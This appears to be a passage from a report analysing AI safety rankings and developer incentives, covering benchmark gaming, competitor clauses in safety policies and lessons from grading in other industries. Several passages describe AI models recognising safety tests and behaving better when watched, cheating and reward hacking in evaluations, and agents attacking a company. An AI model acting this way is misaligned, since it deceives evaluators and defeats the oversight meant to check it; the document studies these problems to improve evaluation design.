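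A sponsor with inaccurate judges can compensate for a low q by raising R, but a higher R also increases the reward for deceiving the judges. In the two-developer game, suppose that for a cost of 8, a developer can train its model so well for the test that the judges always rank it first. At R = 4, cutting corners and training for the test brings 5 + 4 − 8 = 1 against a safe rival, which is worse than the 3 it would get by staying safe. At R = 10, the same strategy brings 7, so cheating becomes worthwhile and the judges become less accurate.

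Developers can also exploit luck. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Arena's public-vote leaderboard had allowed a few companies to test many private variants of a model and submit the best. In simulations, this could let a company with weaker models overtake one with stronger models. If luck typically moves a score by 10 points, the best of ten equally good variants will score about 15 points above their average. Safety evaluators can prevent this by limiting the number of attempts or publishing every result.

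The evidence that developers game tests on a large scale is mixed. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated models' capabilities twice, once from tests whose results leading developers had published and once from tests whose results they hadn't. If developers were training for the tests they advertise, or publishing only flattering results, their models should look more capable on the first group. The difference was not statistically significant. This is reassuring, but the comparison might miss developers that prepare equally for both groups, and how developers treat capability tests may be a poor guide to what they would do to win a large safety prize.

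When Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its index of general capability in September, it gave more weight to private questions "to prevent gaming". By October, 60 per cent of the index relied on private test sets or withheld answers. Artificial Analysis launched its Safety Index five weeks later, combining four public evaluations with one of its own. A developer that wants a better safety score can therefore study most of the tests in advance.

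Chen and colleagues favour a method called tune-before-test, in which the judges give every model the same extra training for the test before scoring it. Training has diminishing returns, so a developer that has already prepared gains little from its head start. The researchers tried this on different sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model, using a test of identifying which noun a pronoun refers to. Without the judges' training, 18 further training steps were enough to change the ranking. With 3,000 steps of the judges' training for every model, the researchers estimated that changing the ranking would take at least 384,668.

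The method probably won't transfer easily to safety, because judges of safety want to know how a model behaves without special preparation, while judges of capability want to know what it can do once it has learned the test's format. Training every model to refuse dangerous requests could hide the differences that safety judges are looking for. Developers would also have to let outsiders train their closed models. The method might be more useful for measuring dangerous abilities, such as how much a model knows about making weapons, because there judges want to see the most it can do.

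Training a model for a safety test can also make it safer. A developer that makes its model resist all of FAR.AI's attacks has closed some routes to misuse, even if others remain. FAR.AI keeps some of its attacks unpublished, and a sponsor could use hidden attacks like these to check whether an improvement extends beyond the published ones.

### Models that recognise tests

Keeping test questions private doesn't help if a model can detect that it is being tested. Even a model that has never seen the question may detect the test because the company in the scenario doesn't exist or the files are unusually tidy. OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers, according to *AI safety*, a news page on AIAIAI.FYI.

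If a model can tell when it is being tested, it can rank above a safer one. Suppose model A cheats on 20 per cent of ordinary tasks but recognises 95 per cent of tests and never cheats on those. Judges will see it cheat on about 1 per cent of tests. Model B never recognises a test and cheats 5 per cent of the time everywhere. Judges will see B cheat five times as often as A, even though it cheats only a quarter as often in real use.

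A very low cheating rate could mean that a model is honest or that it is good at spotting tests. Mistaking test-spotting for honesty may become a bigger problem as models improve, and it would favour the most capable developers, which are also near the top of most safety rankings. But models don't spot every test, or at least don't all behave well when they do. Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026) reports that all five frontier models in an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute cheated.

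Arena uses requests from real conversations, which should make its test harder to recognise, although its agents still worked in an isolated environment with no real accounts. Records of how models behave for actual customers would be better evidence, but companies hold those records, so judges would again depend on access that they can be refused.

### What imperfect scores are good for

Supporters of rankings can accept most of these criticisms and still find the scores useful, because some of the gaps are very large. Finding a universal jailbreak for the strongest models in FAR.AI's test would cost at least 240 times as much as finding one for Grok 4.5. In the reward-hacking test, the plausible range for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, too wide to separate it confidently from its nearest rivals but far below Grok 4.7's 50.9 per cent. A customer choosing an agent to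 handle important files would be unwise to ignore that difference just because the test is imperfect.

For many purposes, scores are also better than relying on developers' own evidence. Faisal notes that most public evidence about safety comes from developers, and before FAR.AI's leaderboard, they mostly compared their safeguards with those of their own earlier models. An outside test that applies the same attacks to every model gives them less room to choose a flattering comparison.

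A sponsor could therefore reward large gaps and treat small ones as ties. If it ignored differences of less than 5 points on a 100-point scale, luck would decide fewer prizes. But a developer level with its rival could then let its score slip by 4 points without losing money, and if the rival did the same, both could slip further without losing any. The sponsor could avoid this threshold by basing payments on the size of the gap, as in yardstick competition. With the institute's scores, the doubtful gap of 0.01 between Z.ai and Alibaba would then have almost no effect on what they were paid, while the gap of 2.33 between Anthropic and Mistral would have a large one.

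## What AI developers have gained, lost and changed since they were graded

The Future of Life Institute published its first index in November 2024 and its fourth in July 2026, so companies have had about 20 months to respond to their grades. No money is attached to the grades, and they can influence companies only if customers, employees, investors or governments value a reputation for safety. Most of the evidence on whether they do comes from Anthropic, which ranked first again in 2026 and has built much of its public image on safety.

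### The race to the top

Anthropic's leaders believe in what they call a race to the top, in which competition leads companies to strengthen their safeguards. As Anthropic (2026) explained in February, it hoped that publishing its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for managing catastrophic risks, would encourage other companies to write similar policies, which might then become industry standards or laws.

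Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He has sometimes seen the same effect with customers and the media.

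Suppose a safety practice costs a company $20 million a year but attracts ten researchers, each worth $3 million a year more than the next-best candidate. The company gains $30 million a year from the practice, which is more than it spends. A rival can win back its share of the researchers by copying the practice, and then neither company can drop it without losing staff. This could raise standards across an industry without any sponsor, but only for practices that cost less than the extra value of the recruits.

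Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted policies broadly similar to its own within a few months of its release in September 2023, and that some companies later built similar filters against requests about biological weapons. California, New York and the European Union went on to require policies of this kind. Anthropic is judging its own influence, but the order of events supports its account. The policies spread slowly, though. Meta published one 17 months after Anthropic did, and in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still urging four of the nine companies it graded to publish a full one.

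Amodei admits that the strategy has a drawback. A company can do more to raise other companies' safety standards if it is in the lead, but being in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

Rinehart argues that competition improves alignment. He bases this on tests by Petri, an AI agent that puts other models through realistic conversations and tries to provoke deception, sabotage or flattery. Another model scores the results. Scores for misalignment fell sharply during 2025, even as models became more capable, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all made significant progress.

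These scores probably reflect real improvement, but they don't show that competition caused it. xAI competes for many of the same customers, yet Rinehart calls it "a different story altogether". Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, welcomed the audits as a metric to "hill-climb on", which carries the usual risk that models learn to pass the test without becoming safer. Rinehart says there is no guarantee that the trend will continue, and three months after his article, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

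Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had made the opposing case a year earlier in *Clear-Eyed AI*. He accepted that competition fixes some faults, because customers complain about unreliable models and when one company solves a problem, its rivals must quickly do the same. But he argued that this pressure can't ensure that every developer is safe enough, and wanted minimum safety practices to "lift up the floor".

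When ChatGPT began to flatter customers too much in April 2025, they noticed at once and OpenAI hurried to fix it. A rare danger can go unnoticed for much longer. If a model had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a catastrophe each year, there would be a 99 per cent chance of a decade without one.

### Customers, recruits and investors

A developer with a reputation for safety can still have very large sales. Anthropic had revenue of $16.286 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Potential AI Harms and Business Costs* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who read the company's prospectus, noted that growth then slowed in the third quarter.

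Sales alone can't show whether customers pay for safety, because the three highest-ranked companies also build some of the most capable models. Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute in London, suggest that safe companies may earn a "trust premium" in the form of customers, partners and staff, but they don't measure it. Measuring it would require cases where buyers chose between equally capable models with different safety records.

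Amodei's account is the most direct evidence available that safety practices attract recruits, but he has an obvious interest in believing it. He doesn't say how many people joined because of a safety practice, or name any rival that copied one as a result.

The same reputation can attract people who leave when the company disappoints them. In *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, Nolan (2026) reports that several prominent safety researchers have broken with Anthropic in recent months. Some argue that it has pushed the industry closer to recursive self-improvement, in which developers use AI models to build more capable successors. In November, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, and more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. Ranking first did little to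 protect Anthropic from critics who judged it by an absolute standard.

Investors have sent one encouraging signal. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent when the market opened. In the earlier example, where winning the race was worth $1 trillion and each month of delay reduced the chance of winning by one percentage point, a six-week delay would cost about $14 billion, so investors who reasoned this way should have sold.

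But one morning's trading is weak evidence. Rumours had spread over the previous weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, and a breakthrough could raise the share price by itself. In the same essay, Amodei also called for laws that would limit the pace of every developer, so investors may have liked the prospect of rivals slowing down more than they liked Anthropic's own delay.

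Anthropic's shareholders also have limited power to reward or punish it. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a special share will let the founders largely run the company indefinitely. The founders could therefore accept costs that an ordinary board might refuse, but they could also ignore shareholders who wanted more caution.

Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and reads it as ruling out a slowdown unless the whole industry takes part. If companies believed that investors rewarded caution, they would have good reason to advertise it. The six-week delay a month later suggests that Anthropic was willing to do more than it had told investors, at least for a limited time. It was also moving more than 100 people from the teams that build its models to safety and security work, after already moving dozens.

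### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic's clearest loss involved the United States government. In July 2025 it signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon later wanted to use Claude models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic asked for assurances that the Pentagon would not use them for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the negotiations failed.

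In February 2026 President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label that keeps defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the military.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two legal grounds. In August a federal judge in California ruled against the government on one of them. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that she called the government's action "unlawful retaliation". A month later, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other ground by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing work the Pentagon considered authorised, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply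 chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

The $200 million contract was worth only about 1.2 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, but the dispute could cost the company much more. Anthropic warned investors of "significant reputational harm" however the case ends, and said that customers might delay or forgo purchases (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also warned of "political backlash" over its positions on AI safety (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). Companies list almost every conceivable danger in a prospectus, so these warnings don't show that customers have left.

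A conflict with the government can also affect rivals. When officials restricted Anthropic's most capable models in June, a commentator told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might hesitate before releasing its next model. He thought Anthropic had hurt itself most by getting into such a fight.

Anthropic lost a customer in the Pentagon dispute because it refused some uses of its AI, which is a warning for anyone who wants governments to reward the safest developer with contracts. An official who buys AI for an army has good reasons to prefer a supplier that sets no conditions, so the government may punish restraint that a safety panel would praise. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers also criticised Anthropic's "questionable military engagements" despite its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the institute told it to set stronger safeguards for military use.

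### Changes between editions of the index

The institute has expanded its index from six companies in 2024 to nine in 2026, and companies have become more willing to answer its questions. Tegmark recalls almost no interest in its survey at first. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five of eight companies took part in the December 2025 edition. Five of nine did so in 2026, so participation seems to have levelled off. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*.

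Tegmark told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions". That would be valuable even if no company's ranking changed, because someone answering a question about whistleblowers may notice that their company has no policy on them. But Tegmark has a stake in the index's success, and outsiders can't observe the discussions he describes.

Companies have also published fuller plans. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated safety frameworks. Google DeepMind's now covers manipulation, misalignment and the use of models inside the company. But some frameworks lack measurable thresholds, independent audits or clear rules about who decides. OpenAI's leaders can override its internal safety advisers, and outsiders can't tell which body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives'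 consent.

Meta rose from sixth to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh, the largest changes in rank. Meta had described in more detail how it identifies risks, and it offers rewards to outsiders who find faults that could lead to a catastrophe. The institute found no progress to highlight at xAI and no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

Meta's rise in rank exaggerates its improvement, because one of the two companies it passed was xAI, which was getting worse. Meta might have passed xAI without changing anything. Meta also completed the 2026 survey and xAI did not, so part of the gap between them may reflect what each disclosed. xAI's decline shows that the prospect of another public grade doesn't always stop a company from getting worse.

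Over the same period, the four highest-ranked companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, all weakened or dropped some of their most important promises. These were pause commitments, in which a developer pledges to stop developing or releasing a model if its dangers become too great for its safeguards. The institute's reviewers complained that a "moving goalpost" had undermined safety policies across the industry.

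The retreat had little visible effect on the ranking. The four companies still hold the first four places, and Meta rose by two. The leaders all retreated, and the companies below them were in no position to overtake them. Z.ai and Alibaba, for instance, have published no safety framework.

### Competitor clauses

Some of the companies justified their retreat by pointing to their rivals. A competitor clause lets a developer relax its safeguards if a rival has weaker ones. In a GovAI brief, *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found explicit or implicit competitor clauses in six companies' policies as of October 2025.

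| Company and date of policy | Wording | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" | Allows weaker safeguards if a rival passes, or is about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protection |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" | Allows weaker safeguards if a rival's are weaker, overall risk hardly rises and OpenAI remains more protective than the rival |
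| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | "only if all relevant organisations provide similar levels of protection" | Treats some safeguards as effective only if the whole industry adopts them, and allows weaker security if similar public models have it |
| Meta, February 2025 | "would not occur without this particular model" | Keeps a model out of the highest risk level if the same disaster could happen without it |
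| Microsoft, February 2025 | "over and above currently available tools and information" | Counts only the ability a model adds to what people can already get, including from open-weight models |
| Amazon, February 2025 | "in excess of other publicly available research or existing tools" | Similar to Microsoft's, though it may not cover rivals' models |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI gave a detailed justification. They reasoned that strong safeguards on one model may prevent very little harm if a terrorist can already get help from an equally capable one. Williams and colleagues point out that this holds only if the terrorist knows about the model with weaker safeguards, can switch to it easily and gains nothing from using both models together.

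The developer must also judge its rival's model correctly, although rivals keep many of their safeguards secret. In May 2025 Anthropic could not say for certain whether even its own Claude Opus 4 had crossed a danger threshold. A company under commercial pressure may be tempted to underestimate its rivals' safeguards.

The justification is much weaker for accidents and loss of control, because every careless developer adds its own risk. In the earlier example, three developers with a 1, 2 and 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster each year created a total risk of 12.7 per cent. If the safest developer let its risk rise to 10 per cent, the total would rise to 20.6 per cent, and if the remaining developer did the same, it would reach 27.1 per cent.

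OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than its rival limits the damage, but perhaps not by much. Suppose its safeguards stop 99 of every 100 dangerous requests and the rival's stop 90. OpenAI could weaken its safeguards until they stopped only 91 and still be more protective, though it would let through nine times as many as before. Preventing such a drop would depend mostly on its other condition, that overall risk must not rise meaningfully, and OpenAI itself would decide whether that condition held.

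Standards can also fall through many small steps. If companies make ten decisions that each raise the total risk by 5 per cent, the total rises by 63 per cent, although each company could honestly call its own contribution small. Williams and colleagues note that other industries rarely allow this kind of reasoning. An airline would struggle to persuade a regulator that it could cut safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

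Competitor clauses excuse a developer for approaching the safety level of its worst rival, which undermines a reward for being safer than all of them. A safety ranking could make such a clause easier to use. OpenAI's policy requires the company to rigorously confirm a rival's weakness, and a bad grade from independent experts would be useful evidence. Judges could discourage companies from using these clauses by deducting points from any that do.

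### Anthropic's new policy on pausing

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its competitor clause with a policy that depends more openly on what rivals do. It had previously committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Firstpost reports that the company also blamed a lack of effective regulation.

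Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July and was still current in early December, presents the change as a response to a collective action problem, which is a form of the race to the bottom. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

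The policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic plans to maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse and publish regular reports on the risks of its models. Security strong enough to resist well-resourced thieves, such as some governments, is now only a recommendation. An appendix explains how rivals' conduct affects Anthropic's promises.

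| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a clear lead in building a highly capable model | To delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes its lead is significant |
| Every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can show that the risk is contained | To match or exceed those competitors' safety, and to delay if necessary |
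| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| It has no clear lead, and at least one close competitor can't show that the risk is contained | No promise to delay, though it would "strongly consider" a pause |

The first two promises concern extremely advanced models, such as one that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost. The second applies only if every close competitor is also safe, so one careless company is enough to release Anthropic from it. If four competitors each independently had an 80 per cent chance of meeting that condition, the chance that all four would meet it is only 41 per cent.

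Even so, the second promise makes sense in a stag hunt, where each developer wants to be safe if the others are. It applies only if Anthropic has "strong evidence" about its competitors, which outside judges with access to the competitors' models might provide. The third promise works like a yardstick, because a rival's improvement raises the level that Anthropic must try to reach. Competitors' progress therefore has some influence on Anthropic even without a prize.

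According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's old policy started from strong safeguards, which the company could weaken if its rivals did not match them. It now starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them only if rivals do so or if it has a clear lead. Williams and Freund fear that other companies will use this change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

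They nevertheless became more positive about the change after studying it. Anthropic had not lowered its existing protections, and they had doubted that it would ever pause under the old policy. That policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had become dangerous, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause. The new risk reports let Anthropic acknowledge a danger without having to stop, which makes it easier to be honest but also easier to continue.

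Some of Anthropic's supporters felt misled. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new policy, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been able to revise its commitments if competitors didn't make similar ones. He accepted that people had easily got the impression that it was binding itself. A reader replied in the comments that employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thought it better to break the commitments openly than silently later.

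Judges should check whether a company behaves worse after it weakens its promises. So far, Anthropic's record under the new policy is mixed but not alarming. It finished an automated system for finding weaknesses in its safeguards almost three months early, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, and it described its six-week delay as a proactive choice. Both accounts come from the company itself, and neither shows what it would do if a dangerous rival were about to overtake it.

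### What caused the changes

The index can't have caused every change in companies' safety policies, because some came before it. OpenAI published its first safety policy in 2023 and Google DeepMind published its first in May 2024, before the institute had graded any developer. Anthropic broadened its competitor clause in October 2024, a month before the index's first edition.

Later changes have several possible causes. The institute links the fuller policies to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe, and a company that must publish a policy by law will do so whatever its grade. In the December 2025 edition, grades for current harms fell considerably, largely because of what Cumming calls "horrific incidents" involving ChatGPT. A company might then improve its safeguards because of lawsuits and bad publicity, and its grade would rise even though grading had not influenced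 the decision.

The institute also revised its indicators between editions, and its reviewers choose their own weights, so the same conduct can earn a different grade in a different year. Small changes in a grade are therefore especially hard to interpret.

Researchers have no ungraded group of otherwise similar companies to compare with the graded developers. The closest substitute is the companies that the index has never covered. Williams and colleagues found that 13 organisations had published safety frameworks by October 2025. Eight of them, including Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, had never appeared in the index. Microsoft and Amazon published their first frameworks in February 2025, the same month as Meta, which the institute had graded three months earlier. DeepSeek and Z.ai, which the institute had also graded, still had no frameworks in 2026.

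Being graded in this index was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a company to publish a framework. The comparison can't rule out a smaller effect, because the companies differ in many ways and other raters have scored some of the companies this index didn't grade.

Better data could help distinguish between the explanations. The institute could ask its current reviewers to grade the 2024 evidence, with the dates removed, by the current indicators. Any difference from the original grades would show how much the measurement had changed. Researchers could also compare safety measures that the law requires with those that only the index rewards. If companies improved on the legally required measures and neglected the others, the law would be the more likely cause.

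A small experiment could test the institute's influence more directly. The institute could write ten recommendations for each of the nine companies it grades, publish a random half of the 90 and seal the rest with an auditor. If companies had adopted 15 of the 45 published recommendations a year later but only 6 of the 45 sealed ones, publication would be the most likely reason for the difference. The experiment would measure the effect of public advice, which may be larger or smaller than the effect of rank. Companies would go without the sealed advice for a year, so the institute should leave urgent recommendations out.

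AI companies hold the most useful records for measuring the value of a safety reputation. Their recruiters know how many candidates accept offers before and after a new grade or a broken promise, and can ask those who decline why. Their sales teams know which contracts they lost to a competitor with a similar model and a better safety record. Companies have little reason to publish these figures, but they could share them in confidence with an independent researcher, who could test Amodei's claim about recruits across several companies.

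## What safety and quality rankings did in other industries

Restaurants, heart surgeons, polluters and carmakers have had published grades for much longer than AI companies. Some of these ratings began in one place before another, or covered only some firms, so researchers could compare those with ratings to those without. The results vary widely, and seem to depend on who acts on the rating, how much is at stake, whether those being rated can get a better grade without doing better work, and whether harm is common enough to check the grades against it.

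### Restaurant hygiene grades

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later, the county voted to require restaurants to display their hygiene grades in the window. Inspectors had scored kitchens out of 100 for years, but restaurants didn't have to show customers the results. From January 1998, a score of 90 or more earned an A, 80 to 89 a B and 70 to 79 a C. Restaurants that scored below 70 got a card showing their numerical score.

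*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that compulsory hygiene grade cards raised restaurants' hygiene scores by 5.3 per cent, after allowing for two changes in how inspectors calculated the scores. The study followed 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998. Inspectors arrived at random times, and some cities made the cards compulsory later than others, so the study could compare restaurants with and without cards over the same period.

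Customers paid attention to the cards. Before they were introduced, a restaurant's revenue didn't change with its hygiene. Afterwards, revenue rose by 5.7 per cent at restaurants with an A and 0.7 per cent at those with a B, and fell by 1 per cent at those with a C. The average restaurant took in about $260,000 a year, so an A was worth roughly $13,000 a year more than a B.

The scores became less trustworthy. Before the cards, their distribution was a smooth curve, but afterwards an unusual number of restaurants scored exactly 90. Jin and Leslie thought the most likely reason was that inspectors overlooked a fault when a restaurant was a point or two short of an A. They used hospital records to check whether kitchens had really become cleaner. Where the cards were compulsory, admissions for food-related illness fell by 20 per cent compared with the rest of California and with other digestive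 illnesses.

Nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide have since adopted restaurant grading, and officials or commentators cited that figure in 61 per cent of the debates identified by Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. Ho and colleagues had planned to use hospital admissions in a trial of grading around Seattle, but found that admissions varied too much for the trial to detect even a 20 per cent fall. To understand why Los Angeles had looked so different, they collected hospital records from 1983 to 2009.

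The longer record showed that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had struck Southern California, peaking around 1994. The main source was apparently a single egg ranch. Cases were already falling when Los Angeles introduced the cards, and they also fell in places without them. In 1998, the reported salmonella rate dropped by 20 per cent in Los Angeles and by 41 per cent in neighbouring Orange County, which didn't grade its restaurants. Ho and colleagues applied the original method to the rest of Southern California, as if those counties had introduced cards too, and found much the same "effect". The effect disappeared when they compared Los Angeles with those counties.

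In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that admissions had fallen in Los Angeles relative to central and northern California. They accepted that the fall was not significant compared with the rest of Southern California, but suggested that the cards might also have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, find this implausible because the region covers 55,000 square miles and the decline began four years before the cards. Inspectors also needed months to reach more than 20,000 restaurants, yet the supposed effect appeared across the whole region within the first quarter of 1998.

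The critics have the stronger argument. But they didn't re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, so there is still good evidence that customers cared about the grades and that restaurants got higher ones. We don't know whether fewer people fell ill.

Restaurant grading has had problems elsewhere too. *Fudging the Nudge*, which examined more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions, found flaws in how cities designed and carried out grading. The Transparency Policy Project reports that Ho found grade inflation in San Diego and large inconsistencies between inspectors in New York. In San Francisco, how the city presented its scores mattered a lot. According to *Digitizing Disclosure*, posting them on the review site Yelp reduced customers' intention to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12 per cent relative to others. A prominent warning reduced it by a further 9 per cent, and restaurants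 that received a warning were less likely to receive another.

### Surgeons who avoided the sickest patients

In December 1990, New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for coronary bypass surgery, an operation that routes blood around blocked arteries. It added rates for individual surgeons in 1992, and Pennsylvania began publishing both that November. Both states adjusted the figures for how ill the patients had been. Early studies, almost all from New York, found large improvements in care.

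Those studies looked only at patients who had the operation, and a surgeon can lower the death rate among them by choosing healthier patients. Suppose 100 people need surgery. Eighty are fairly healthy, and 2 per cent of them will die if a surgeon operates. The other 20 are very ill, and 10 per cent of them will die with surgery and 20 per cent without it. A surgeon who operates on everyone can expect 3.6 deaths, a rate of 3.6 per cent. One who turns away the very ill can expect a published rate of 2 per cent, but 5.6 of the 100 people can be expected to die.

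Surgeons who have examined a patient know things that no state database records, so they can turn away patients who are sicker than the data indicate. A perfect adjustment for illness would remove the temptation to do this, but it would need the missing information.

*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) avoided the problem by studying elderly heart attack patients, whether or not they had surgery. Heart attacks are emergencies, so surgeons' preferences have little influence on which patients arrive at the hospital. The study compared New York and Pennsylvania with the rest of the United States from 1987 to 1994, and used each patient's hospital stays and costs in the previous year as a measure of illness.

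After the report cards appeared, the patients who received bypasses in the two states were 4 to 5 per cent less ill than before, relative to those elsewhere. Heart attack patients showed no such change, so the difference came from who received surgery. Surgeons performed more bypasses, but all the extra operations went to healthier patients, who benefited slightly. Sicker patients received fewer angioplasties, a less invasive way of opening arteries, and did worse. Their readmission rate for heart failure rose by about 2 percentage points, from a base of 9.4 per cent. Their death rate rose by 0.8 points in one version of the analysis but did not change significantly in the other. Average hospital spending per patient rose by about 4 per cent.

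The one clear benefit of the report cards was that more of the sickest heart attack patients reached teaching hospitals, where the care was probably better. But Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run. When they compared the two states only with Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey, they still found harm to sicker patients, although the rise in costs was no longer significant. In a survey that the study cites, 63 per cent of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates.

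The data end in 1994, too early to show whether surgeons became more skilled over time. According to Healthcare Economist's *Do Surgeons Strategically Select Patients to Improve Scores* (2012), later research by Chen and Meinecke found that public report cards lead to both better care and more selection of patients. That seems plausible, because a surgeon worried about a published score has reason to try both.

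### Polluters with good and bad ratings

KLD Research and Analytics rated the environmental and social records of American companies for investors who wanted to avoid irresponsible ones. In *How firms respond to being rated*, Chatterji and Toffel (2010) studied what several hundred companies did after KLD expanded its coverage. Companies with poor environmental ratings later improved more than those with better ratings or none. They improved most where improvement was cheap or where they had more to gain from it, for example because they were in a heavily regulated industry.

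Bad performers often improve anyway, because they have more easy changes left to make. Comparing them with unrated companies helps rule out this explanation, but KLD didn't choose the companies it covered at random. Another study, by Sharkey and Bromley, tracked the toxic emissions of companies that KLD added between 2001 and 2004. Chicago Booth's *One Way to Tame Polluters* reports that being rated prompted a response whatever the rating was.

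A rating can change behaviour without being accurate. Chatterji, Levine and Toffel (2007), in *How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?*, compared KLD's ratings of companies with their later pollution and violations of environmental rules. Companies with more KLD "concerns" went on to have slightly more of both. KLD's "strengths" didn't accurately predict either. If judges of AI safety are also better at identifying poor performers than good ones, a sponsor would make fewer mistakes by fining the company in last place than by rewarding the one in first.

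A good rating can reduce the behaviour it rewards. In a sample of 379 companies from the 1990s, companies cut their charitable giving by about a quarter immediately after KLD rated them highly for generosity, according to BYU Marriott (2022). *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) suggests that executives feared extra scrutiny and looking careless with shareholders' money. Financial analysts and large investors did eventually penalise the companies with favourable ratings. The highly rated companies had also given more than others for many years beforehand, so the fall was probably not just a return to normal after one unusual year.

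The effect depended on an audience that disliked what KLD was praising, much as the Pentagon disliked Anthropic's limits on military use.

### Cars designed for the crash test

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, has crashed new cars and graded them from "good" to "poor" since 1995. In its original frontal test, 40 per cent of the car's front hits a barrier. By 2012 nearly every new model earned the top grade, which could have meant that cars were now safe in frontal crashes generally or only in the kind tested.

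The institute then added a harder test, in which only the outer quarter of the car's front, on the driver's side, hits the barrier. This resembles clipping a tree or a pole, and the force misses much of the structure that carmakers had strengthened. Of the first 11 mid-sized luxury cars tested, two were rated good, one acceptable and eight marginal or poor. The companies that made them had excellent engineers, who had solved the problem posed by the earlier test.

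Carmakers redesigned their models, and grades on the new test improved within a few years. In 2016 the institute took seven small sport utility vehicles that had earned a "good" on the driver's side and crashed them on the passenger's side. Only one did well enough to earn a "good" there too. Some manufacturers had reinforced only the side that the institute tested. The institute began grading the passenger's side the following year, and 10 of the first 13 mid-sized cars it tested earned a "good".

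Designing for the test still saved lives, because structural reinforcement protects a driver even if the manufacturer added it only to win an award. According to the institute's research, a driver in a car rated good on the original frontal test is 46 per cent less likely to die in a frontal crash than one in a car rated poor. For the harder test, the figure is 12 per cent. These figures may be somewhat too high, because careful people may prefer well-rated cars, and the institute can adjust for a driver's age more easily than for caution.

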